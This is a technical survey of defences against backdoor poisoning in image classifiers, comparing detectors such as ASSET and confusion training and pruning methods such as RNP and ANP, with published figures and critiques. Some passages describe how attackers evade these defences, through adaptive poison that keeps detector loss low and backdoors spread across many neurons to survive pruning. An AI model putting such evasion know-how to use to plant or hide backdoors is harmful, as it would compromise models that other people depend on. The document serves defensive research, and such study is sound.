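Suppose the detector has ten classes and gives each a score of 1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0. If it gives one class a score of 10 and the other nine a score of 0, the mean is still 1, but the variance is (9² + 9 × 1²) ÷ 10 = 9. Lowering the variance makes the scores more even across classes, and raising it pushes some scores well above the rest, no matter which classes they are. Ordinary images should therefore end up with more even scores than poisoned ones.

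If the suspect dataset has labels, ASSET raises the cross-entropy loss in the second step because this separates the images sooner. Clean images then tend to have a loss near 2.3, the value for guessing at random among ten classes, and poisoned images have a higher loss. The first step uses the variance even when the clean set has labels, because a small random batch may contain no images from some classes, which would make a loss based on labels less steady.

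### Why one loop is not enough

This simple version fails when poison is rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, only about one in sixteen batches of 128 images contains a poisoned image. The ascent step raises the average loss of the batch, so clean images almost entirely determine the step's direction.

It also struggles with attacks that take many epochs to work. The defender has to train the detector for longer so that it learns the trigger, and a large network can memorise individual images in that time. The network then gives a low loss to every image in the clean set and a high loss to every image in the suspect dataset, clean or poisoned.

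Both problems would disappear if the ascent step used only poisoned images. The defender cannot identify these in advance, but a rough selection helps. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop, called poison concentration, that picks the most suspicious images from each suspect batch before the ascent step.

The inner loop takes the outputs of an ordinary backdoored model, trained on the suspect dataset, and feeds them to a small network with 128 hidden neurons. This network learns to output 0 for images from the clean set and 1 for images from the suspect batch. Ordinary images look the same in both groups, so the best output for them is about one half. Poisoned images appear only in the suspect batch, so the network can output a value near 1 for them. The network's small size limits how much it can memorise.

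The inner loop greatly improved detection of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. Without it, the detector caught only 39.0% of the poisoned examples and flagged 37.3% of the clean images. With it, the detector caught 99.5% of the poisoned examples. (The paper reports a false-positive rate of 5.24% for this experiment but 0.55% elsewhere for the same attack, so one of them is probably a misprint.) At a 20% poisoning rate, the detector caught 96.6% without the inner loop and 99.9% with it.

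ASSET's whole procedure took about an hour on one graphics card, and half of that time went to training the backdoored model. Confusion training took an hour and three quarters on the same type of card. Pan and colleagues found that ASSET's alternating steps were stable in practice, but they left explaining why the steps converge to later theoretical work.

### Two automatic thresholds

ASSET doesn't use a removal budget to determine how many images to select in each batch or how many to flag at the end.

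Selecting a clean image in the inner loop is worse than missing a poisoned one, because clean images in the ascent step would weaken the separation. The number of poisoned images also varies by chance from batch to batch. ASSET therefore converts the small network's losses into adjusted outlyingness, which measures how far a loss lies from the bulk of its batch and allows for a lopsided distribution. It selects images that score at least 2, so it can take many images from one batch and few from another.

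At the end, the aim is to catch as much poison as possible. The obvious method is to fit two bell curves to the detector's losses, one for each group. When poison is rare, however, the fit tends to split the clean images between both curves and ignore the poison. ASSET instead uses three steps:

1. Set aside the half of the dataset with the highest loss.
2. Fit a single bell curve to the other half.
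3. Flag every image in the whole dataset whose loss is so high that the curve's density there is below one in a million.

If the fitted curve has a standard deviation of 1, this cut-off lies about five standard deviations above its centre. The cut-off is less cautious than that distance suggests, because the lower half of a bell curve is narrower than the whole, so a curve fitted to it underestimates the spread of the clean images' losses. If clean losses followed a perfect bell curve and poison were rare, the cut-off would flag about 1% of clean images. Most of the false-positive rates that Pan and colleagues measured are lower.

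The method assumes that no more than half of the dataset is poisoned, so setting aside the top half of the detector's ranking can remove all the poison before the fit, provided the ranking is correct. The limit applies to the dataset as a whole, so poison can make up most of the target class. In a test with exactly half of the dataset poisoned, ASSET missed 4 of 25,000 patched images. ASSET can also handle several target classes, and it caught between 86.8% and 100% of each attack's poison when four attacks targeted four classes of CIFAR-10 at once.

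### Poison in unlabelled data

Self-supervised learning, which DBD uses as a defence, is itself open to attack. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the unlabelled images, and the backdoor can survive when someone later trains a classifier on the learned features with clean labelled data. Confusion training needs labels, and most older detectors are designed to examine one labelled class at a time.

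Pan and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a popular self-supervised method. Two attacks pasted a visible pattern onto half of the target class's images. The third, CTRL, hid its trigger in the frequencies of 1% of the images.

| | Checkerboard patch | Coloured square | CTRL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET, detection rate | 91.5% | 96.0% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| ASSET, false-positive rate | 0.67% | 0.25% | 0.69% | 0.54% |
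| Beatrix, the best of five others, detection rate | 0.88% | 2.76% | 73.4% | 25.7% |

Much of ASSET's average lead of 69.3 points comes from the two patch attacks, which barely worked. Without a defence, the model assigned only 404 and 435 triggered test images to the target class, and a detector that looks for a backdoor's effects has little to find in such a model. CTRL was the only serious threat, with an ASR of 81.4%, and ASSET led Beatrix by 24 points on that attack. The comparison also put the older detectors at a disadvantage, because Pan and colleagues had to adapt them to run on all the images together instead of class by class.

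ASSET's detection rate was at least 91.3% with three other self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10 and at least 88.6% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the main CTRL test, removing the flagged images reduced the ASR to 2.47% without reducing accuracy. A defender who does not know how many classes the final task will have can guess, because the detection rate stayed above 92% with anywhere from 5 to 1,000 detector outputs. The false-positive rate rose to 2.81% at 1,000 outputs.

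Poison in self-supervised learning may also be detectable without a clean set. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that poisoned images mixed with the target class in SimCLR's features, where SCAn caught only 28% of them. But the poisoned images were much closer to one another than ordinary images were. A filter that removed the densest cluster caught 99.6% of the poison at a 1% rate, with no false positives, but took an hour and a half. A faster version took about ten seconds but was more sensitive to its settings. With one setting, it caught 96.6% of the poison but also flagged 10.2% of the clean images. With another, it flagged only 0.4% of the clean images but caught 80.1% of the poison, and the retrained model still had an ASR of 43.8%.

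### Poison in fine-tuning data

Feature-based detection, like ABL's early-loss signal, can be less reliable when training starts from a pre-trained network. In Pan and colleagues' plots, the features of clean and poisoned images overlapped more after fine-tuning than after training from scratch.

The figures are averages over four attacks, two tested when fine-tuning a whole network and two when training only its last layer.

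| Detector | CIFAR-10, TPR / FPR | STL-10, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 97.2% / 0.50% | 96.8% / 0.31% |
| Confusion training | 63.8% / 5.33% | 94.0% / 5.91% |
| SPECTRE | 70.4% / 11.3% | 39.1% / 15.7% |

Pan and colleagues report in their abstract that ASSET beats the best existing method by 33.2 points. In their CIFAR-10 table, however, SPECTRE scores 70.4%, which is 26.8 points behind ASSET. The 33.2-point figure is close to ASSET's 33.4-point lead over confusion training, so they may have overlooked SPECTRE.

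On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, ASSET led confusion training by only 2.8 points. Confusion training's average on CIFAR-10 is low mainly because it flagged nothing against one attack, Blended at a 20% poisoning rate. It averaged 85% on the other three attacks.

A small difference in detection can determine whether the backdoor works after retraining. Against the Blended attack on STL-10, confusion training detected 98.7% of the poisoned images and ASSET detected 99.6%. At a 20% poisoning rate, the missed images were 0.26% of the original dataset for confusion training and 0.08% for ASSET. After retraining, the attack success rate was 90.2% with confusion training and 1.44% with ASSET.

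### How good must the clean set be?

ASSET needs few clean images, at least against easy attacks. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the clean set for BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10, both at a 5% poisoning rate. With ten images, one per class, ASSET caught 98.2% of the BadNets images and all of the Blended ones, with false-positive rates of 1.04% and 0.18%. With 5,000 images, it caught 99.5% of the BadNets images and again all of the Blended ones. They did not report the same test for Narcissus or for lower poisoning rates, where ten images might work less well.

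What the images show matters more than how many there are. In another BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the clean set came from a different dataset:

| Source of the clean set | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.6% | 0.81% |
| STL-10 | 87.3% | 3.21% |
| Traffic signs | 0% | 100% |

ASSET still worked acceptably when its small clean set was drawn from other everyday photographs. When the clean set consisted of traffic signs, however, ASSET flagged every clean image in the training data and none of the poisoned ones. Lowering the loss on signs does little to lower it on photographs of frogs and ships, so this step no longer cancels the step that raises the loss on clean training images.

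Poison in the clean set is just as harmful. One BadNets image among the 1,000 trusted ones reduced the detection rate from 99.5% to 85.4%, and five reduced it to 78.7%. With ten, ASSET detected only 0.16% of the poison, or 4 of 2,500 images. The descent step lowers the loss on the poisoned images in the clean set, and because all the poisoned images share a patch, it lowers the loss on the rest of the poison too.

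A defender could easily leave poisoned images in the clean set. A random sample of 1,000 images from this dataset would contain about 50 poisoned ones, and inspectors as accurate as those in the Meta-Sift study would miss about five of them. Photographs from an independent source avoid this problem but may match the dataset less closely.

### Unbalanced classes

Real datasets rarely have classes of equal size, as CIFAR-10 does. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one class larger than the other nine and relabelled poisoned images from the small classes as the large one. At a ratio of 100 to 1, if the large class had 5,000 images, each small class would have 50. Their own method, RPP, flags images whose predicted probabilities barely change when random noise covers the picture. The table averages their results over ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

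| Detector | Ratio 2 to 1, TPR / FPR | Ratio 100 to 1, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 62.2% / 26.0% | 8.0% / 6.1% |
| Confusion training | 74.8% / 13.3% | 3.7% / 6.5% |
| RPP | 91.2% / 10.8% | 71.3% / 13.2% |

When classes are imbalanced 100 to 1, ASSET and confusion training are close to useless. Lin and colleagues say this is because detectors rely on statistics for whole groups of images, which the largest class dominates.

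At 2 to 1, ASSET caught 53.3% of BadNets images and flagged 31.4% of clean ones, whereas Pan and colleagues had measured 99.5% and 0.55% on balanced data. Such a mild imbalance seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Lin and colleagues used a slightly different network and ran each detector with its recommended settings, so ASSET may need more tuning than its original results suggest. Lin and colleagues also had a competing method to promote. But their test does support ASSET's most distinctive result. At the same ratio, ASSET caught 89.0% of Narcissus images, close to the original 92%, while confusion training caught 10.6%.

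### When the attacker knows the defence

ASSET assumes that poisoned images will have a high loss under its detector. Pan and colleagues tested it against an attacker who adjusts the poisoned images to keep that loss low. In the harsher version of the test, the attacker knows the method, the networks, the suspect dataset and the clean set. The defender then trains a new detector on the adjusted data.

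| Attack | TPR / FPR | ASR with no defence | ASR after ASSET | ASR after ASSET and unlearning | Accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 60.6% / 1.47% | 93.1% | 58.3% | 3.21% | 94.5%, 89.4% |
| Blended | 98.1% / 0.49% | 83.7% | 8.41% | 0.46% | 94.1%, 91.2% |
| WaNet | 65.3% / 5.41% | 41.2% | 11.4% | 2.45% | 93.3%, 88.7% |
| ISSBA | 80.6% / 0.03% | 84.1% | 22.5% | 0.87% | 94.4%, 93.6% |
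| Label-consistent | 41.4% / 37.3% | 95.6% | 20.3% | 0.53% | 93.9%, 71.2% |
| Sleeper Agent | 85.4% / 0.14% | 34.2% | 2.35% | 0.63% | 94.4%, 92.3% |
| Narcissus | 36.0% / 17.6% | 25.3% | 5.49% | 1.21% | 94.9%, 92.0% |

ISSBA uses a different faint trigger for each image, and Sleeper Agent is a clean-label attack that works through a network's features. The attacker's adjustments hid much of the poison but also weakened several of the attacks. With no defence in place, disguising Narcissus cut its attack success rate from 99.7% to 25.3%.

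Removing the flagged images left three attacks with an ASR above 20%. Pan and colleagues therefore added an unlearning step like ABL's, using the flagged images, which brought every ASR below 4%. In most cases, clean accuracy fell by between one and five points. Against the label-consistent attack it fell by almost 23, because ASSET had flagged 37.3% of the clean images and the model unlearned those as well.

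The attacker did much worse without knowing which networks the defender would use. When the attacker prepared the images for ResNet-18 and the defender used VGG-16, ASSET caught at least 83.4% of the poison in every attack, and the ASR never exceeded 9%, even without unlearning. Keeping the detector's design secret helps, though this test covered only one pair of networks, and an attacker could prepare for several.

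## How does Reconstructive Neuron Pruning find backdoored neurons?

ASSET and confusion training both need the poisoned dataset. Someone who downloads a finished model, or pays another company to train one, may never see that dataset, and has only the model's weights and perhaps a few hundred clean images. Neuron pruning, a defence for this situation, assumes that a few neurons carry the backdoor, so that setting their weights to zero disables it and leaves the rest of the model working.

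### Fine-pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) relies on the observation that a trigger activates neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean images through the model, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons, least active first, until accuracy has dropped by a set amount. With a limit of about 4%, pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for a speech backdoor and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign backdoor. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed.

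Liu and colleagues then tested a backdoor that used the same neurons as ordinary recognition. On the face model, pruning removed the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. They therefore added a second step, fine-tuning, which briefly trains the model further on clean data.

Fine-tuning alone often fails because gradient descent hardly changes a neuron that clean images never activate. Fine-tuning alone left the speech backdoor with an attack success rate of 43.5%, compared with 2% for pruning followed by fine-tuning. But if the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary recognition, clean images activate those neurons and fine-tuning can change them.

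Newer attacks often survive this pruning. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports a backdoor whose attack success rate stayed high through most of the pruning and fell only when clean accuracy also fell substantially.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

A more sensitive test is to disturb the network itself. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias, a constant added to its inputs, by 1 + ξ. They chose the values of δ and ξ, within a small range of ±ε, that most increased the loss on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored models misclassified more images than a clean model did, mostly as the target class, even though no image contained a trigger. Their explanation is that a slightly larger bias can switch on a backdoor neuron that is normally silent.

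Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then solves this problem:

choose the masks to minimise α × (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean images under the worst disturbance)

The second term lowers the masks of neurons that make the model fragile. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, and removed every neuron whose final mask value was below 0.2. They count each filter as one neuron, so ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons despite its 11 million weights. With so few masks to learn, 500 clean images were enough.

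Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the average ASR from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. But searching more thoroughly for the worst disturbance could make ANP less effective. With ten search steps instead of one, the ASR of the Blended attack after pruning was 31.34% instead of 0.46%, because too many harmless neurons also looked sensitive.

### Unlearn, recover, prune

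Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) also raises the loss on clean images, but changes the network much more. Li and colleagues, the team that developed it, used 500 clean images and three steps:

1. **Unlearn.** Train the model by gradient ascent on the clean images, changing any of its weights, until accuracy on them is no better than guessing (10% on CIFAR-10). This usually takes between 5 and 15 epochs.
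2. **Recover.** Freeze the damaged weights and give each filter a mask that starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1. Adjust only the masks, by ordinary gradient descent on the same images, to bring the loss back down.
3. **Prune.** Go back to the original model and remove the filters whose masks fell below a threshold.

RNP applies gradient ascent to clean images to remove everything except the backdoor, whereas ABL applies it to images suspected of being poisoned. The damage to the network does not matter because the third step discards the unlearned weights and keeps only the list of filters to remove.

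The threshold matters a great deal. These are the results for BadNets on ResNet-18:

| Remove filters with masks below | Filters removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Li and colleagues say that the masks of backdoor filters fall almost to zero. In this test, none fell below 0.2 and only five fell below 0.5, so the masks are more useful for ranking filters. A defender without the trigger cannot measure the ASR and has to choose the threshold some other way. Li and colleagues prune until clean accuracy has dropped by about two points, which here means a threshold between 0.7 and 0.75.

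### Why the two steps work at different scales

Li and colleagues call the first step neuron-level because it can change every weight, and the second filter-level because it can only turn whole filters down. To see why this difference helps, suppose a simplified model has one filter that detects frogs and another that detects the attacker's patch, and the model is given a clean picture of a frog.

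| | Score for "frog" | Score for "airplane" | Probability of "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| After unlearning | 0.5 | 2 | 18% |
| Frog filter turned off | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Patch filter turned off | 0.5 | 0 | 62% |

Unlearning has weakened the frog filter and made the patch filter respond to images without a patch. Recovery cannot strengthen the frog filter because a mask cannot exceed 1, so it can reduce the loss only by lowering the patch filter's mask. The lowered mask shows which filter to remove. If recovery could change every weight, it might restore the original scores of 4 and 0, along with the backdoor, without identifying the patch filter.

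Li and colleagues give a slightly different explanation. They think the dormant backdoor filters' masks fall because recovery reuses those filters to replace some of the lost clean features.

They compared all four combinations of scales on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, looking at how strongly the network's layers still responded to the patch:

| Unlearning | Recovery | Effect on the backdoor |
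|---|---|---|
| Every weight | Every weight | Hardly any |
| Whole filters | Whole filters | Hardly any |
| Whole filters | Every weight | Weaker in deep layers, still present in shallow ones |
| Every weight | Whole filters | Removed |

The ASR after pruning confirmed that the last combination worked best, though this comparison covers only one attack.

Li and colleagues also tested the method with one step removed at a time. Without recovery, clean accuracy fell to between 12% and 41% on five attacks. Without unlearning, the ASR stayed above 90% on all five, so they concluded that unlearning is indispensable.

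A later test by some of the same researchers casts doubt on that conclusion. In *Expose Before You Defend*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) learned masks without unlearning and reduced the average ASR to 7.53% across ten attacks, compared with 1.37% when they unlearned first. The 2023 test may have pruned too little. For BadNets, the model's clean accuracy was 93.39% without unlearning and 93.40% with no defence, so the pruning probably removed few filters or none. Unlearning seems to make the ranking more accurate, but masks learned without it still provide some information about which filters are backdoored.

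Li and colleagues assumed in 2023 that unlearning clean images mainly changes clean neurons, so in the test without recovery they removed the neurons that had changed least. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) found instead that the neurons that changed most when a model unlearned clean images also tended to change most when it unlearned poisoned ones. If that holds generally, the test removed the wrong neurons, and its low accuracy is weak evidence that recovery is necessary.

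Two later defences use this weight change directly. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* resets weights in the neurons that changed most, then fine-tunes the model. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) flags neurons with unusually large changes, then retrains the model. In one example, two neurons in the final layer scored 23.20 and 12.43, when any score above 3.5 counted as suspicious.

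### Results in the original tests

Li and colleagues tested RNP on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 under twelve attacks, most with a poisoning rate of 10%. Every defence had 500 clean images.

| Defence | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.34% | 93.54% |
| Fine-pruning | 56.45% | 85.75% |
| I-BAU | 21.77% | 88.07% |
| ANP | 14.25% | 90.64% |
| NAD | 13.65% | 88.10% |
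| RNP | 5.03% | 92.18% |

The feature collision attack accounts for much of RNP's lead over ANP. Its ASR was 74.75% after ANP and 1.80% after RNP. Without it, the average ASR is 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for RNP. ANP achieved a lower ASR than RNP on three attacks: Trojan (1.00% against 2.23%), Dynamic (9.20% against 15.24%) and AWP, which plants a backdoor by changing a model's weights (0.67% against 1.04%).

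RNP removed fewer neurons than ANP in all twelve cases. For BadNets, RNP removed 41, less than 1% of the network, whereas ANP removed 94. For feature collision, RNP removed 155 and ANP removed 199. This probably explains why RNP kept more of the model's accuracy.

On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, RNP reduced the average ASR across five attacks from 93.89% to 8.87%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.98% to 85.91%. ANP's accuracy averaged 72.91% because it dropped to about 53% on SIG and feature collision.

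Masking the deepest layers removed the backdoor most cleanly. When Li and colleagues restricted the masks to the last of ResNet-18's four blocks, the ASR of BadNets fell to 6.50% with no loss of accuracy. Masks on the first block alone left an ASR of 9.98% and cut accuracy to 73.37%.

RNP also reduced the success rates of two attacks designed to make backdoor neurons resemble clean ones. The rates fell to 13.22% and 18.09%, compared with 24.81% and 54.01% with ANP.

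### Where RNP fails

The main tests used thousands of poisoned images. Both pruning methods damaged the model badly when given fewer. The figures here are for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned images | ANP: ASR / accuracy | RNP: ASR / accuracy | RNP and fine-tuning: ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.53% / 91.61% | 0.20% / 92.22% | 3.78% / 92.64% |
| 2,500 | 1.63% / 78.83% | 0.32% / 90.26% | 2.51% / 90.18% |
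| 500 | 75.80% / 59.42% | 5.29% / 84.80% | 4.45% / 86.59% |
| 250 | 0% / 14.42% | 0% / 56.32% | 0.46% / 77.29% |

(Li and colleagues label the last row 0.05%, but 250 images are 0.5% of the dataset.)

In the third row, which matches the running example, RNP lowers accuracy by almost eight points. ANP's ASR of zero with 250 poisoned images means little, because the model's accuracy is only 14.42%. Li and colleagues suspect that a backdoor learned from few examples is harder to separate from the clean neurons. This is a serious limit, since many attacks work at these poisoning rates.

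RNP also performed poorly on EfficientNet-B0, a small network designed to use little compute. It removed three backdoors but reduced accuracy from about 76% to between 64% and 68%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sparse neurons of lightweight networks. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because RNP worked well on MobileNet-V2, another lightweight network. After a BadNets attack, RNP reduced that network's accuracy only from 92.89% to 91.67%.

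More clean data can make the result worse. As the clean set grew to 5,000 images, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for some attacks, with the label-consistent and Dynamic attacks affected most. Li and colleagues suggest that these triggers cover the whole image and are easy to confuse with clean features. A simpler cause may also contribute, since ten times as many images means ten times as many ascent steps in each epoch, and the model can go far past the point where unlearning should stop. In a separate test, going from 10 to 15 epochs also greatly reduced accuracy for four of five attacks, without lowering the ASR further.

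### What the unlearned model reveals

After the first step of RNP, the model can no longer classify clean images correctly but still has its backdoor, and it assigns nearly all clean images to the target class. The defender can therefore identify the target class by checking which class the model predicts most often. This worked every time for all ten attacks that Li and colleagues tried. Neural Cleanse, which has to reconstruct a possible trigger for each class, found the target class 95% of the time for Trojan but only 15% for SIG and never for feature collision.

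Knowing the target class helps someone who still has the training data, because most feature-based detectors begin by looking for a suspicious class. The unlearned model can also help find the poisoned images. STRIP measures how stable a prediction is when other images are laid over the input. In *Expose Before You Defend*, Li and colleagues ran it on the unlearned model instead of the original, and its average AUROC over ten attacks rose from 53.91%, little better than guessing, to 90.94%. For the SIG attack, AUROC rose from 28.65% to 81.29%. For an attack based on adversarial noise, which STRIP already detected well, it fell from 97.82% to 92.93%.

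Fine-tuning on random wrong labels, which resembles confusion training, prepared the model almost as well, with an average of 87.92%. It is less clear why these methods work. Li and colleagues say in one part of their explanation that triggered images should have higher entropy than clean ones, and in another part that they should have lower entropy. A defender would have to check which is true before relying on entropy.

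Unlearning also makes a backdoor easier to remove with ordinary methods. Plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.29% on the original models and 6.88% on the unlearned ones, but it lowered the unlearned models' accuracy by 2.5 points more.

### Independent tests

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared pruning methods on twelve known attacks, using each method's default settings. It also tested CLP, from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022). CLP needs no images because it uses only the weights to calculate how strongly each filter could react to a change in its input. It then removes the most reactive filters. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model instead of pruning it, in a way that shrinks unusually large weights.

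The averages below come from the individual results that Xu, Liu and colleagues report for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a default poisoning rate of 5%.

| Defence | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 93.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 56.3% | 92.5% |
| CLP | 22.7% | 91.4% |
| RNP | 22.7% | 89.6% |
| ANP | 15.8% | 91.5% |
| FT-SAM | 5.4% | 91.6% |

RNP did worse than ANP on both measures, reversing the original ranking, and did no better than a method that uses no data. For Blended, the ASR after RNP was 57.98%, compared with 0.33% in the original test. The lower poisoning rate may explain part of this, but the settings probably matter more. Li and colleagues chose RNP's threshold separately for each attack, and the BadNets results show that changing it by 0.05 can have a large effect.

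Narcissus, which also defeated ABL, kept an ASR of 94.59% after RNP and 49.18% after ANP. RNP reduced Adaptive-Blend's ASR to 1.56%, but clean accuracy fell to 78.63%.

RNP may also transfer poorly to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches rather than mainly through convolutional filters. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) used RNP to try to remove an owner's hidden watermark from DeiT, an image transformer trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 0.08%, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, and the watermark stayed intact. A watermark differs from an attacker's backdoor, but the loss of accuracy suggests that the recovery step failed.

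### Can a pruned backdoor return?

A pruned model can have a low ASR and still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took models that ANP and other methods had repaired and trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images. These included a few poisoned images, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. The ASR of the ANP models rose by about 82 percentage points on average. Clean models given the same training did not acquire the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of it.

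Min and colleagues found that one kind of repair lasted. When they fine-tuned a model on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger, the ASR stayed low even after the extra training. This moved the model further from its backdoored state than the other repairs did. A defender rarely has the trigger, but one who still has the training data and can find some of the poisoned images could correct their labels and fine-tune on them in the same way.

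Fine-tuning on clean data can also bring a backdoor back. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) tested a different pruning method that estimates how much a trigger would change each neuron. Pruning alone left an ASR of 69.89% for Trojan on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning after pruning preserved accuracy but raised the ASR for BadNets back to 100%. In the RNP tests, fine-tuning raised the ASR only slightly, at most from 0.20% to 3.78%. None of these later studies tested whether models repaired by RNP relearn a backdoor as easily as those repaired by ANP.

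### Backdoors spread across many neurons

Xu, Liu and colleagues also examined why pruning works. They measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the real trigger to an image. In models with known backdoors, some neurons' outputs changed far more than those of any neuron in a clean model. This supports the idea that a few neurons are mostly responsible for a backdoor, even in attacks designed to hide in a model's internal features.

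An attacker who controls training can avoid that concentration. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested an attack that spreads the backdoor across the network, using poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Its ASR was 85% to 95% after RNP and 84% to 94% after ANP, while clean accuracy stayed above 91%. FT-SAM, the strongest defence in their comparison, still left an ASR of 77% to 80%. Because the attacker must control training, the attack mainly threatens people who download a model or outsource its training, and RNP was designed for these people.

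## What detection rates and false positives have been published?

Three papers compare detectors of poisoned examples under ordinary supervised training, all on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. In each paper, the team's own detector came first: confusion training for Qi and colleagues, ASSET for Pan and colleagues, and SCR for Yang and colleagues.

### Average and worst results

In 2023, Pan and colleagues tested eight detectors against seven attacks, with poisoning rates from 0.05% for Narcissus to 10% for WaNet. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors against twelve attacks at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. The nine included AGPD, which examines the gradients of a model's activations, and SAM-Beatrix, which applies Beatrix to a model trained in a way that strengthens backdoor-related activations.

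The figures are detection rate / false-positive rate in per cent, calculated from the results for individual attacks. The worst detection rate and the worst false-positive rate can come from different attacks.

| Detector | ASSET test, average | ASSET test, worst | SCR test, average | SCR test, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 40.0 / 6.4 | 0 / 12.1 | – | – |
| Activation clustering | 48.9 / 32.0 | 0 / 44.9 | – | – |
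| Spectral signatures | 52.0 / 3.6 | 0 / 16.6 | – | – |
| ABL, used as a detector | 60.4 / 3.2 | 0 / 13.5 | – | – |
| SPECTRE | 68.2 / 3.0 | 0 / 16.6 | 86.0 / 3.1 | 37.5 / 32.9 |
| Beatrix | 70.0 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 3.0 | 81.2 / 3.9 | 40.8 / 5.1 |
| Confusion training | 83.5 / 5.0 | 0 / 9.0 | 80.3 / 2.8 | 0 / 5.6 |
| ASSET | 95.8 / 1.5 | 90.7 / 8.1 | – | – |
| SCAn | – | – | 40.0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0.0 |
| FLARE | – | – | 41.3 / 10.3 | 0 / 49.7 |
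| AGPD | – | – | 71.2 / 4.1 | 0 / 18.2 |
| PSBD | – | – | 74.1 / 19.9 | 0.2 / 26.4 |
| SAM-Beatrix | – | – | 83.2 / 5.0 | 63.7 / 5.0 |
| SCR | – | – | 99.7 / 2.0 | 98.2 / 5.9 |

Many of these averages are far from the result on any single attack. FLARE's 41.25% combines five attacks on which it caught at least 88% of the poisoned images with seven on which it caught 7% or less. On one of those seven, which used a different faint trigger for each image, FLARE flagged 0.88% of the poisoned images and 49.66% of the clean ones, probably because it split the images into two groups and labeled the wrong one as poisoned. SCAn's average is low because it failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of the twelve attacks, which count as 0% detection. On the other five, it caught at least 90% of the poisoned images and flagged almost no clean ones.

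A single attack can also determine which method has the higher average detection rate. ASSET's average is higher than confusion training's only because of Narcissus, where ASSET caught 23 of the 25 poisoned images and confusion training caught none. On the other six attacks, confusion training's detection rate averaged 97.5% and ASSET's 96.4%, though ASSET flagged only 1.7% of clean images, compared with 5.0% for confusion training.

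Among the methods compared with SCR, SPECTRE had the highest average detection rate on CIFAR-10, SAM-Beatrix on CIFAR-100 (68.8%) and confusion training on Tiny ImageNet (87.0%). SCR averaged more than 99.8% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

### One detector, three results

Qi and colleagues compare detectors on eleven CIFAR-10 attacks, most of which poison only 0.3% of the training set, or 150 images. Several detectors appear in more than one of the three comparisons, with quite different averages (again detection rate / false-positive rate in per cent).

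| Detector | Confusion-training test | ASSET test | SCR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 41.2 / 3.7 | 48.9 / 32.0 | – |
| STRIP | 57.7 / 10.0 | 40.0 / 6.4 | – |
| Spectral signatures | 63.2 / 12.7 | 52.0 / 3.6 | – |
| SCAn | 69.7 / 1.0 | – | 40.0 / 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 95.3 / 5.6 | 68.2 / 3.0 | 86.0 / 3.1 |
| Confusion training | 99.0 / 1.4 | 83.5 / 5.0 | 80.3 / 2.8 |

The attacks and poisoning rates differ, but so do the rules for how many images a detector may flag. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE need a removal budget. Suppose a share *p* of the dataset is poisoned and the tester lets a detector flag *b* times the true number of poisoned images. Every flagged image that is not poisoned must be clean, so:

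FPR = (*b* − TPR) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

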